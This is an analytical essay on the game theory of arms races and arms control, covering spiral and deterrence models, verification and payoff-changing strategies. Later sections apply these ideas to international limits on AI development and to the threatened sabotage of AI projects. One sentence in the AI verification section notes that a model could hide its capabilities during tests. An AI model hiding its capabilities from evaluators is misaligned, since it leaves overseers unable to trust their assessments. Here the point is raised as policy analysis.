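The table simplifies, since some rivals respond well to either policy and others to neither. A government that does not know its rival's motive has to weigh the error in the top left cell against the one in the bottom right. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that if Americans were unsure of Soviet intentions, they should build up their arms. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, they would need the weapons, and if it was not, they would only have wasted money. According to Jervis, Perle was describing the views of his employer,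 Senator Henry Jackson, but seems to have shared them. The argument works only if a peaceful Soviet Union would not have taken the American build-up as a threat.

Suppose that firmness towards a fearful rival does 1 unit of harm, conciliation of an expansionist does 3, and the right policy does none. If f is the probability that the rival is fearful, the expected harm is f from firmness and 3(1 − f) from conciliation. Conciliation is the better choice if f is above 75 per cent. This threshold would be 50 per cent if the two errors were equally harmful, and 90 per cent if conciliating an expansionist were nine times as harmful. Two advisers who agree about a rival's likely motive can therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about how harmful each error would be.

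The risk of conciliation also depends on the rival's strength and on what is conceded. MIT OpenCourseWare advises particular caution if the rival is strong, because a strong rival is more likely to think its threats produced the concession, and if the concession would increase the rival's power to take more. Yielding to a claim that both sides know to be illegitimate is also dangerous, because it sets a wider precedent. But some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors or their claims as illegitimate. Conciliation may be safer with them, since they are less likely to interpret it as weakness.

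A state that can survive misjudging a rival has time to learn more about it. In his work on the security dilemma, Jervis describes how Britain, as an island, could wait after the Napoleonic Wars until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in grave danger by then.

Jervis advises governments that cannot tell whether a rival is fearful or expansionist to choose a policy that will not fail disastrously if their assumption is wrong. That means combining threats and a visible willingness to fight with promises and attention to the rival's interests. He concedes that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

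### How much a rival's arming reveals

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose that a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be expansionist or fearful. An expansionist state always arms, and a fearful one arms 90 per cent of the time. If the rival arms, the probability that it is expansionist is

(0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5/0.95,

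or about 53 per cent. Out of 200 such rivals, 100 expansionists and 90 fearful states would arm, so a government that sees only the weapons has learned very little.

A state can learn more by making an offer. Suppose that 70 per cent of fearful states and 20 per cent of expansionist ones would accept a proposed limit on missiles. Of the same 200 rivals, 70 fearful states and 20 expansionist ones would accept. Acceptance would raise the probability that the rival is fearful from 50 per cent to 78 per cent, just enough to justify conciliation if conciliating an expansionist state does three times as much harm as taking a hard line with a fearful one. Refusal would raise the probability that the rival is expansionist to 73 per cent.

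These results depend on the starting belief and on the offer. A government that initially sees an 80 per cent chance that its rival is expansionist will still think this slightly more likely than not after the rival accepts the same offer. The size of a costly signal matters because if 60 per cent of expansionists would accept an offer in which they give up little, acceptance raises the estimated chance that the rival is fearful from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

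A government also learns nothing from a rival's answer if it would interpret every possible answer as hostile. Jervis cites Dulles's view of Khrushchev's troop cuts in the mid-1950s as an example of states finding threatening motives in acts that a disinterested observer would consider at least partly cooperative. If Dulles thought an aggressive Soviet Union was as likely to make the cuts as a peaceful one, the cuts gave him no reason to change his mind. He could have been right about that, but would have needed grounds other than his existing distrust.

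### When arming should alarm a rational government

Arming is weak evidence of expansionism if, as assumed, 90 per cent of fearful states arm. If few of them did, new weapons would be strong evidence of expansionism. The table gives the two types equal prior probabilities and again assumes that expansionists always arm.

| Chance that a peaceful rival would arm | Probability that a rival that arms is expansionist |
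|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

To interpret a rival's missiles, a government therefore needs to know how frightening it looks to that rival. Kydd (1997) built this second uncertainty into a formal model in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*. Each state is either greedy or interested only in security, and does not know which the other is. Each gathers some imperfect information about the other's motives, which leaves it either trusting or fearful, but neither knows what the other has learned. The states decide whether to build arms and whether to attack, and in a second round they decide again whether to attack. The side that strikes first has an advantage.

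Kydd shows that a build-up can rationally increase fear, without the psychological bias that many earlier writers had used to explain growing suspicion. In one equilibrium, trusting security seekers do not build but fearful ones do. A state that sees its rival hold back can conclude that the rival is peaceful, while one that sees its rival build can rule out that it is a trusting security seeker and should become more suspicious. Two fearful states that want only security can therefore make each other more afraid, even though both are reasoning correctly.

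Kydd also finds that even fearful security seekers can sometimes hold back and show that they are harmless. This is especially likely for weak states and for states that a race or a war would hurt badly. Unlike cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their restraint does not depend on the prospect of many future rounds.

If a rational state knows that a peaceful rival would also have built up its forces, the build-up does not change the state's estimate of its rival's motives, as in the last row of the table. The state remains as suspicious as it was before. A government that has recently expanded its own forces should therefore infer less from its rival's response than from an unprovoked build-up.

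Governments often fail to make this allowance. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China intervening, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. According to Jervis, when China did intervene, American leaders thought only unremitting hostility could explain it. They had in effect put themselves in the first row of the table. India understood China's fears in 1950, but considered China's 1962 attack on India unprovoked and decided that future cooperation was impossible.

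Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare restrict the term "spiral model" to conflicts driven by misperceptions like these, and treat spirals caused by security competition separately. The distinction matters in practice because better knowledge of how a rival sees the world could correct Acheson's mistake, but Kydd's states are fearful without having made a mistake.

Jervis believes that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threats are dramatic and attract attention, while restraint can go unnoticed. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War, for example, made little impression in the West. He acknowledges that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so his examples may not be typical. Assuming that a rival is afraid can also be a mistake. In the 1930s, many in Britain attributed German hostility largely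 to fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war Israeli leaders thought that Egypt was afraid of being attacked.

### Plous's surveys and the perceptual dilemma

A survey of both superpowers' leaders might show whether each side was peaceful but believed the other was not. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Plous (1985) surveyed members of the United States Senate. He could not survey Soviet leaders in the same way, so he used "surrogate" Soviet political elites and supplemented the answers with public declarations from both countries. He concluded that the arms race was better described as a "perceptual dilemma" than as a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides held different views of the payoffs, and neither view was accurate.

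In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) defines the perceptual dilemma as a situation in which each side likes mutual arms reductions best, wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and believes that the other would most like to arm alone. In the notation of the games, both sides rank R first and S last, but each thinks its rival ranks T first.

The definition does not specify whether a side prefers T to P. If both sides do, they have the preferences of the stag hunt, but even if they do not, each does best by matching its rival. In either case, both could safely hold back if they knew each other's preferences. But if each thinks that arming is its rival's dominant action, both will arm.

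For the 1993 article, Plous also asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders. He reported that the results supported the perceptual dilemma, though he accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. But in another Australian survey, which included federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups, respondents described the rivalry more often as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma.

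These answers are weak evidence of what the superpowers wanted. A senator who hoped for American superiority had every reason to say he preferred disarmament. Senators' views mattered because a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but presidents and their advisers made most of the decisions about weapons. The evidence on Soviet preferences came from stand-ins and from official statements, which a government writes to make itself look peaceful. Australian and Israeli legislators had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they were guessing from outside. A leader who endorses "arms reductions" may also mean reductions on terms the other side would never accept.

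Senators' stated beliefs about Soviet preferences are easier to accept, because a person who says he distrusts a rival usually does. But Jervis warns that scholars have to separate what leaders believe from what they want others to think they believe. He adds that some leaders form their views only after they act, to fit what they did.

British officials often discussed asking Hitler directly about his aims, and the United States did ask Stalin about his shortly after the Second World War. A rival's private messages are more informative. The historian Robert Seton-Watson argued that even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have been reassured during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis similarly suggests that Soviet spies may have helped the United States if they found convincing evidence that its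 motives were defensive. But a ruler who knew that his rival was reading his messages could use them to deceive.

A rival's response to cooperation is another test. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) experimentally compared matching the other player's moves from the start with cooperating unconditionally at first and then matching. In a perceptual dilemma, cooperating first could correct the rival's false belief, whereas a rival with the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to exploit the cooperation. Plous later recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives, similar to Osgood's GRIT. The time limit reduces the harm if a state has misjudged its rival.

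### Rivals that are both greedy and insecure

A state can be both fearful and ambitious, though the discussion so far has treated these as alternatives. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than security and "not-greedy" if it would expand only to protect itself. Either kind can be secure or insecure.

| | Secure | Insecure |
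|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Has little reason to compete | Rival in the spiral model |
| **Greedy** | Rival in the deterrence model | Overlooked by both models |

The insecure greedy state is the hardest to handle. Threats restrain its ambition but increase its fear, and concessions have the opposite effect. A defender needs forces that can defeat an attack but are not much use for making one. Jervis gives similar advice to a government that cannot tell which model applies. Glaser also mentions that a rival may have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which case tit-for-tat, which combines firmness with an offer to stop, can end the arms race if the two sides move in turn.

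Glaser's categories also change what counts as evidence against the spiral model. Historians would have to show not only that Germany wanted war in 1914, but that insecurity was not the reason. Fear and expansionist aims can also have a common source. A government that is bad at evaluating its own policies may justify expansion as self-defence and come to believe it, or fail to see that its conduct provoked the alliances it now fears. A survey or an intercepted telegram would confirm that its fear is genuine, but reassurance alone would not end its expansion.

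The defender's policy can also change what a rival wants by strengthening one faction against another. If Moscow made a conciliatory move and Washington responded with a build-up, Soviet hard-liners could say that conciliation had failed. Soviet moderates might reply that the Americans were still reacting to earlier Soviet policies, but Glaser thinks the moderates could not sustain that argument for long unless Washington reciprocated. A government that uses threats to test whether its rival is expansionist may therefore bring expansionists to power there.

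Two states might arm even if each knew the other's motives perfectly. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, analyses a model in which costly arming does not depend on uncertainty about whether a rival wants territory. Each state has a reason to arm because arms also affect how states settle other disputes. Paying for deterrence makes the status quo less attractive, which makes an attack more tempting and forces the other side to arm further. Two such states would have to limit their military competition to reduce their arms, even if neither had ever misjudged the other.

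## What each game demands: trust, verification or neither

A government may not need to know whether its rival is fearful or expansionist, as long as it can see what the rival builds. The common rule of thumb that stag hunts need trust and prisoner's dilemmas need verification works for a single decision, but it is misleading about agreements that have to last for years.

### Confidence and temptation

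In a stag hunt, A will hold back if it is confident that B will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence only assures A that it can gain an advantage by arming, so A will keep an agreement only if it expects B to detect a breach and respond. In deadlock, neither confidence nor inspection gives A a reason to hold back.

In 1982, the political scientist Arthur Stein drew a related distinction between collaboration and coordination. States need to collaborate when acting separately leaves both worse off than they could be, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Their agreement has to forbid cheating and provide some means of detecting it. States need only coordinate when they want to avoid the same outcome and could do so in several ways. For example, two navies that want to prevent collisions have to agree on which side their ships will pass. Neither then gains by switching sides alone, so the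 agreement is self-enforcing.

An agreement in a stag hunt is also self-enforcing once both sides expect compliance. But a state that arms alone still gets its second-best outcome and leaves its rival with the worst, whereas a captain who ignores the passing rule damages his own ship too. States in a stag hunt therefore have more reason to check on each other than the two navies do.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that imperfect verification would be enough to support an agreement not to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks). They model the race as a stag hunt, in which a state breaks the agreement only if it thinks its rival is too likely to break it.

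Suppose that A's trust threshold is two thirds and that A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is holding back. Inspectors would find half of all secret programmes and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability that B is holding back rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75 per cent. This is above the threshold, so A holds back too, even though the inspectors would miss half of all cheating.

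Imperfect verification can also be enough in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however. Suppose inspectors catch a breach with probability p, after which both sides arm in every later round. One round of cheating gains T − R. If the inspectors catch it, the cheater loses R − P in each later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, inspectors need to catch 11 per cent of breaches if δ is 0.9, 67 per cent if δ is 0.6, and all of them if δ is 0.5.

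In a stag hunt, inspection reassures a state that fears being caught unarmed, while in a prisoner's dilemma it deters a state tempted to cheat. Deterrence works only if detected cheating brings a response. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. The United States protested but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989.

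Katzke and Futerman add that a state needs less confidence in its rival's restraint as mutual restraint becomes more attractive than mutual racing. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order their argument requires, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a trust threshold of only 11 per cent. But they also assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If holding back while the rival succeeded were worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold would be 93 per cent. They could reply that a state that raced would probably lose control of its system, which would be about as bad for a rival that had raced as for one that had not. P would then be almost as low as S, and the threshold would fall again. How reliable verification must be therefore depends on how much worse it is for a state to hold back while its rival races than for both to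 race.

### Three strategies and four kinds of uncertainty

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares three ways to slow an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. It considers races driven by different patterns of preferences, with examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war.

If B has stag hunt preferences, a unilateral cut in A's forces may be enough, provided B can see it. If B has prisoner's dilemma preferences, it will exploit the cut unless A makes further restraint conditional on B's conduct, which is tacit bargaining. Negotiation can add a right to inspect and a definition of what counts as a violation. If B has deadlock preferences, neither a unilateral cut, tacit bargaining nor negotiation is enough.

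Some unilateral steps have uncertain effects even when the rival's preferences are known. Suppose A builds defences that make each of B's missiles 10 per cent less effective. As Downs and colleagues explain, B then needs about 10 per cent more missiles, and so pays about 10 per cent more, for the same military effect. If B responds to the higher price by buying 10 per cent less effect, it builds as many missiles as before. If it buys only 5 per cent less effect, it builds more, and if it buys 15 per cent less, it builds fewer.

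The comparison also covers four sources of uncertainty, and inspection helps with some more than others.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What inspectors can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic misrepresentation | B lies about the size of its arsenal | Proof of the lie, if they can reach the weapons |
| Imperfect intelligence | A cannot see what B is building | A more accurate count |
| Problems of interpretation | A sees B's missiles but mistakes the reason for them | Little, since a count does not reveal a motive |
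| Problems of control | B's army breaks a limit without its leaders' approval | Evidence of the breach, but perhaps not of who ordered it |

An agreement can fail in either game if leaders don't fully control what their own state does, because A may retaliate against leaders who wanted to comply. The speed of response also matters. Downs and colleagues suggest that if a state can see and answer its rival's move within a week, analysts should model the race as a game played every week. With rounds that short, the discount factor δ is close to 1, and even a strong temptation to cheat is easier to deter.

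### What inspectors see besides weapons

States rarely agree to inspection, even though it could deter cheating and calm fear. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to what inspectors may also learn about a state's military weaknesses. For example, an inspector who searches a base for banned missiles can also see how to attack it.

In their model, A monitors B, which can try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Let G be what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and M be how much better off B would be newly armed than under A's punishment. A can offer B at most G in return for compliance. B can be trusted to comply if

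δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλM − k.

The left side is the reward B should expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the profit B should expect to make from it. Suppose δ = 0.9, G = 20, M = 100 and k = 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, A must detect at least 38 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, A must detect at least 93 per cent.

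Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum on inspection, which must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the states race or fight even though each would prefer a deal.

The model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect inspection, A could respond to B's arming at least as well as it could without a deal, and both would save the cost of the race. The model largely excludes deadlock, because arming is costly and A can compensate B for giving it up. But a government whose arms industry could veto any treaty might refuse any compensation A offered.

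Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

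Recordings of Saddam's meetings support the claim that he feared for his regime. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. This second claim is less certain, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have wanted him gone even if he had proved that he was disarmed.

States avoid the trade-off when they can monitor each other without help. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the 1972 strategic arms agreements possible, after a similar American proposal had failed in 1964. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could watch under construction, but not aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. The rivalries in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending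 over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Missiles with inspectors, germs without them

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably track them. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Soviet leaders refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors. The CIA even recommended no inspections.

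According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States proposed access to only one production site in the second round of talks. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but thought the scheme was good enough. Soviet political leaders concluded that the army's secrecy concealed incompetence more than strength.

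In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change within a state can make arms control possible, and that the rivals' earlier relationship affects how much verification they want. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings accept light monitoring, while rivals that had expected deception take a calculated risk with intensive monitoring. The INF Treaty fits the second case, since it followed Gorbachev's rise to power and years of accusations of cheating. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

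The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced the American programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

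The Soviet biological weapons programme looks like defection in a prisoner's dilemma by a side that expected no punishment. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also secretly continuing their programme. If Soviet leaders believed this too, inspections of American laboratories might have weakened the case for the Soviet programme.

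An inspection scheme like that of the INF Treaty might not have saved the Biological Weapons Convention. A ballistic missile is large and easy to recognise, whereas the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors would have needed access to many laboratories with commercial and medical secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary, inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces. Both problems arise with biotechnology.

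### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is difficult on both counts too. They are more optimistic about a ban on superintelligence, because they expect superintelligence to require the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on it. But companies also use large data centres to train and run commercial models, so inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden project from ordinary business.

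*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check a limit on the computing power used to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification that use chips, external devices and people. The table draws on both papers.

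| Method | What it can show | How soon it could be ready | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | How many chips are there and whether any leave | Immediately | The site and its equipment |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | After improvements in chip security | Only a general location, if secure |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | After minor changes to existing technology | The site, but not the code |
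| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Under two years to design and test one related device | Models and data, if the device is insecure |
| Power meters and partial re-running of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for the computing power used | After further research and the building of a data centre both sides trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
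| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation, including a secret data centre | With little preparation | Whatever the staff know |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would let a technical body restrict the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. According to its commentary, power use, heat and network traffic can give some clues from outside a building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal what a well-resourced state was doing, since the state could disguise one kind of work as another.

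One proposed verification method is "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors check that too little unexplained time remains for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm how 95 per cent of that time was used, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At that rate, a prohibited training run that needed a million chip-hours could finish in about twelve weeks, or six if better algorithms halved the requirement. Inspectors would have to find the discrepancy before then, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide.

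A state could also spread a forbidden run across many small sites or conduct it at a secret one. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings. Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. But they think that until research advances, a determined state could probably get around the methods that rely on chips and external devices. Tests of the models themselves might also fail, because a model could hide its capabilities.

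Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access. But this would also expose more of a state's secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would solve this in principle, though each side would have to trust that the inspector was impartial and that its rival had no spies on the team.

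Governments may give their own inspectors access that they would refuse to a rival's. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees while a model is in training. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but China's rules give independent evaluators no continuing role in a laboratory. Either arrangement could help a government supervise its companies, but neither would reassure a foreign government that distrusted the supervisors.

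Some agreements need less verification. The United States and China have discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. This resembles Stein's coordination in that both countries want to prevent an accident from becoming a crisis. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that even this mechanism was not operating in mid-November 2026.

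At a meeting in Shenzhen later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If each government prefers to keep humans in control whatever the other does, monitoring is unnecessary. But if either could gain an advantage by letting machines make decisions faster than humans can, inspectors would have to examine military command systems, which states would be very reluctant to show their rivals.

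## Changing the payoffs so that restraint pays

Inspection can reveal a breach, but it does not by itself change what a state gains from one. States can also try to change the payoffs, turning a game in which restraint fails into one in which it can last.

### Jervis's four levers

Jervis lists four changes that make cooperation more likely: a state gains less from exploiting its rival (a lower T), loses less from being exploited (a higher S), gains more from mutual restraint (a higher R) or loses more from mutual arming (a lower P). He applies the list to the stag hunt and to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the four changes have very different effects.

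| Change, for both sides | T, R, P, S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Exploitation gains less | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Stag hunt |
| Mutual restraint gains more | 5, 6, 1, 0 | Stag hunt |
| Being exploited costs slightly less | 5, 3, 1, 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Being exploited costs much less | 5, 3, 1, 2 | Chicken |
| Mutual arming costs more | 5, 3, −1, 0 | Chicken |

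Whether restraint is an equilibrium of the single game depends only on R and T. Once R is above T, S and P also affect the trust threshold. This threshold is 50 per cent in both stag hunts in the table, and would be 33 per cent if S were 0.5 instead of 0.

A lower P also helps in repeated play. If P falls from 1 to 0.5, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.44. But Jervis warns that if mutual arming becomes the worst outcome for both sides, each may try to convince the other that it will never back down. Large gains from cooperation also create an opening for threats. French President Charles de Gaulle, for example, got his way in the Common Market by threatening to break it up.

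Jervis also doubts that trade alone can raise R far enough. He thinks the gains from trade are rarely if ever sufficient to prevent war for states with large and diverse economies. Japan, for example, went to war with the United States even though it had been Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

### A penalty for cheating alone

Suppose that a treaty penalises a state that arms while its rival holds back. The penalty costs the cheater f, and inspectors detect the breach with probability v. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, arming alone is now worth 5 − vf on average. Mutual restraint is worth more if

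3 > 5 − vf, or vf > 2.

A penalty of 4 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if inspectors detect more than 50 per cent of breaches. A penalty of 8 does so if they detect more than 25 per cent, and a penalty of 2 is too small even if they detect every breach.

The states still need some trust. The table shows how much they need with a penalty of 4, and how much less they would need if partial compensation raised the victim's payoff, S, to 0.5.

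| Chance of detection (v) | Average T | Trust threshold if S = 0 | Trust threshold if S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

If compensation raised S above P, to 1.5 for example, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival armed. Combined with the penalty, this would make restraint the dominant strategy, so neither state would need to trust the other. Compensation without the penalty would produce a game of Chicken, because each state would still gain by arming alone.

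No court can fine a great power, so the penalty usually has to come from the victim, which may lose more by punishing the breach than by tolerating it. A rival that expects no punishment will treat f as zero, however good the inspectors are.

### Acting alone, in pairs or through institutions

Oye divides the ways of altering payoffs into unilateral, bilateral and multilateral strategies. A state acting alone can buy defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which reduces its own gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one. It can also publicise an agreement to reduce what it would gain by breaking it, or station troops on an ally's frontier, where they would be in danger if it broke its promise to fight.

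Such steps can leave the state that takes them more exposed. A government that stations troops on an ally's frontier reassures the ally, but has more reason to fear that the ally will exploit it. Oye finds the same trade-off in the economist Oliver Williamson's work on firms. A firm that buys machinery suited to only one partner shows that it means to keep the deal, but loses the investment if the partner backs out. General-purpose trucks would be safer because the firm could use them elsewhere, but for the same reason, buying them would not commit the firm to the deal.

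Two states can also link one issue to another. In Oye's example, a government that fears a single damaging devaluation by another country can make future trade concessions depend on that country not devaluing. Linkage can also work where trust and inspection fail. Suppose a government is in deadlock, with T = 5, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0, and its rival offers a trade deal that lasts only while both sides respect a missile limit. If the deal is worth more than 2, the government prefers mutual restraint to mutual arming, but is still tempted to cheat. If it is worth more than 4, R exceeds T and the game is a stag hunt. But a quarrel over trade could then end the missile limit.

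A state can also use bilateral strategies to try to change how a rival understands its interests. In the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Oye's multilateral strategies rely on international institutions. Governments may come to accept an institution's norms as their own, and the information it provides may change what they want. But states generally have to cooperate before they can create such an institution.

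### Survivable missiles as insurance

Nuclear forces that can survive an attack change two payoffs. A rival that secretly builds extra missiles gains less, because it still cannot disarm its opponent, and the opponent loses less by holding back. If this lowered T from 5 to 2.5 and raised S from 0 to 0.8, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt with a trust threshold of only 29 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks), includes a simple version of the nuclear case for comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a first strike a probability π of destroying the rival's arsenal. Success is worth V, failure brings retaliation that costs D, and the attempt itself costs I. Waiting preserves the status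 quo, which is worth about zero. Attacking is therefore better only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, a state with a 90 per cent chance of success would attack for a prize worth about 12. If its rival protected its forces well enough to cut that chance to 10 per cent, the prize would have to be worth 910.

According to Jervis, some American analysts used this kind of reasoning around 1960 to argue that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened silos. The United States would lose some of its ability to coerce Moscow, but Soviet leaders would have less reason to fear a first strike. The United States made the same trade with conventional forces in 1922, when it agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands and Japan accepted a smaller navy.

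Missiles on submarines offer better insurance than missiles in silos. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side's build-up threatens the other. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use against submarines, so if both sides rely on them, neither has a military need to match the other's numbers. Jervis estimated in 1978 that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1 per cent of its national product.

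The insurance lasts only while the submarines can hide. A state could reassure its rival by no longer developing equipment to hunt them, but it might need that equipment to protect its shipping in a conventional war. Jervis suggested that America might benefit from giving up some of that protection. He conceded that a secure rival could use its forces as a shield for aggression elsewhere.

### Threatened sabotage of AI projects

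In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to AI. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a state that sought unilateral dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating measures that rivals could take, from launching cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the chip factories that supply them. Rivals may not need to act, since the threat alone could persuade states to avoid provocative projects.

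Sabotage resembles the treaty penalty, except that the rival imposes it directly. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that successful sabotage leaves the racing state with 0, because it has lost its data centres, and its rival with 3, as safe as under mutual restraint. Racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint if sabotage succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. If the racing state still ended up with 2, sabotage would have to succeed more than 67 per cent of the time. Sabotage that only returned the state to the 3 it had under mutual restraint would not deter it, however often it succeeded.

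The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of success and is worth an average of 1.5 to the rival, while joining the race is worth 1. If sabotage also has a probability w of starting a war, which would reduce the rival's payoff by 20, it is the better choice only if 1.5 − 20w is greater than 1, which means the risk of war must be below 2.5 per cent.

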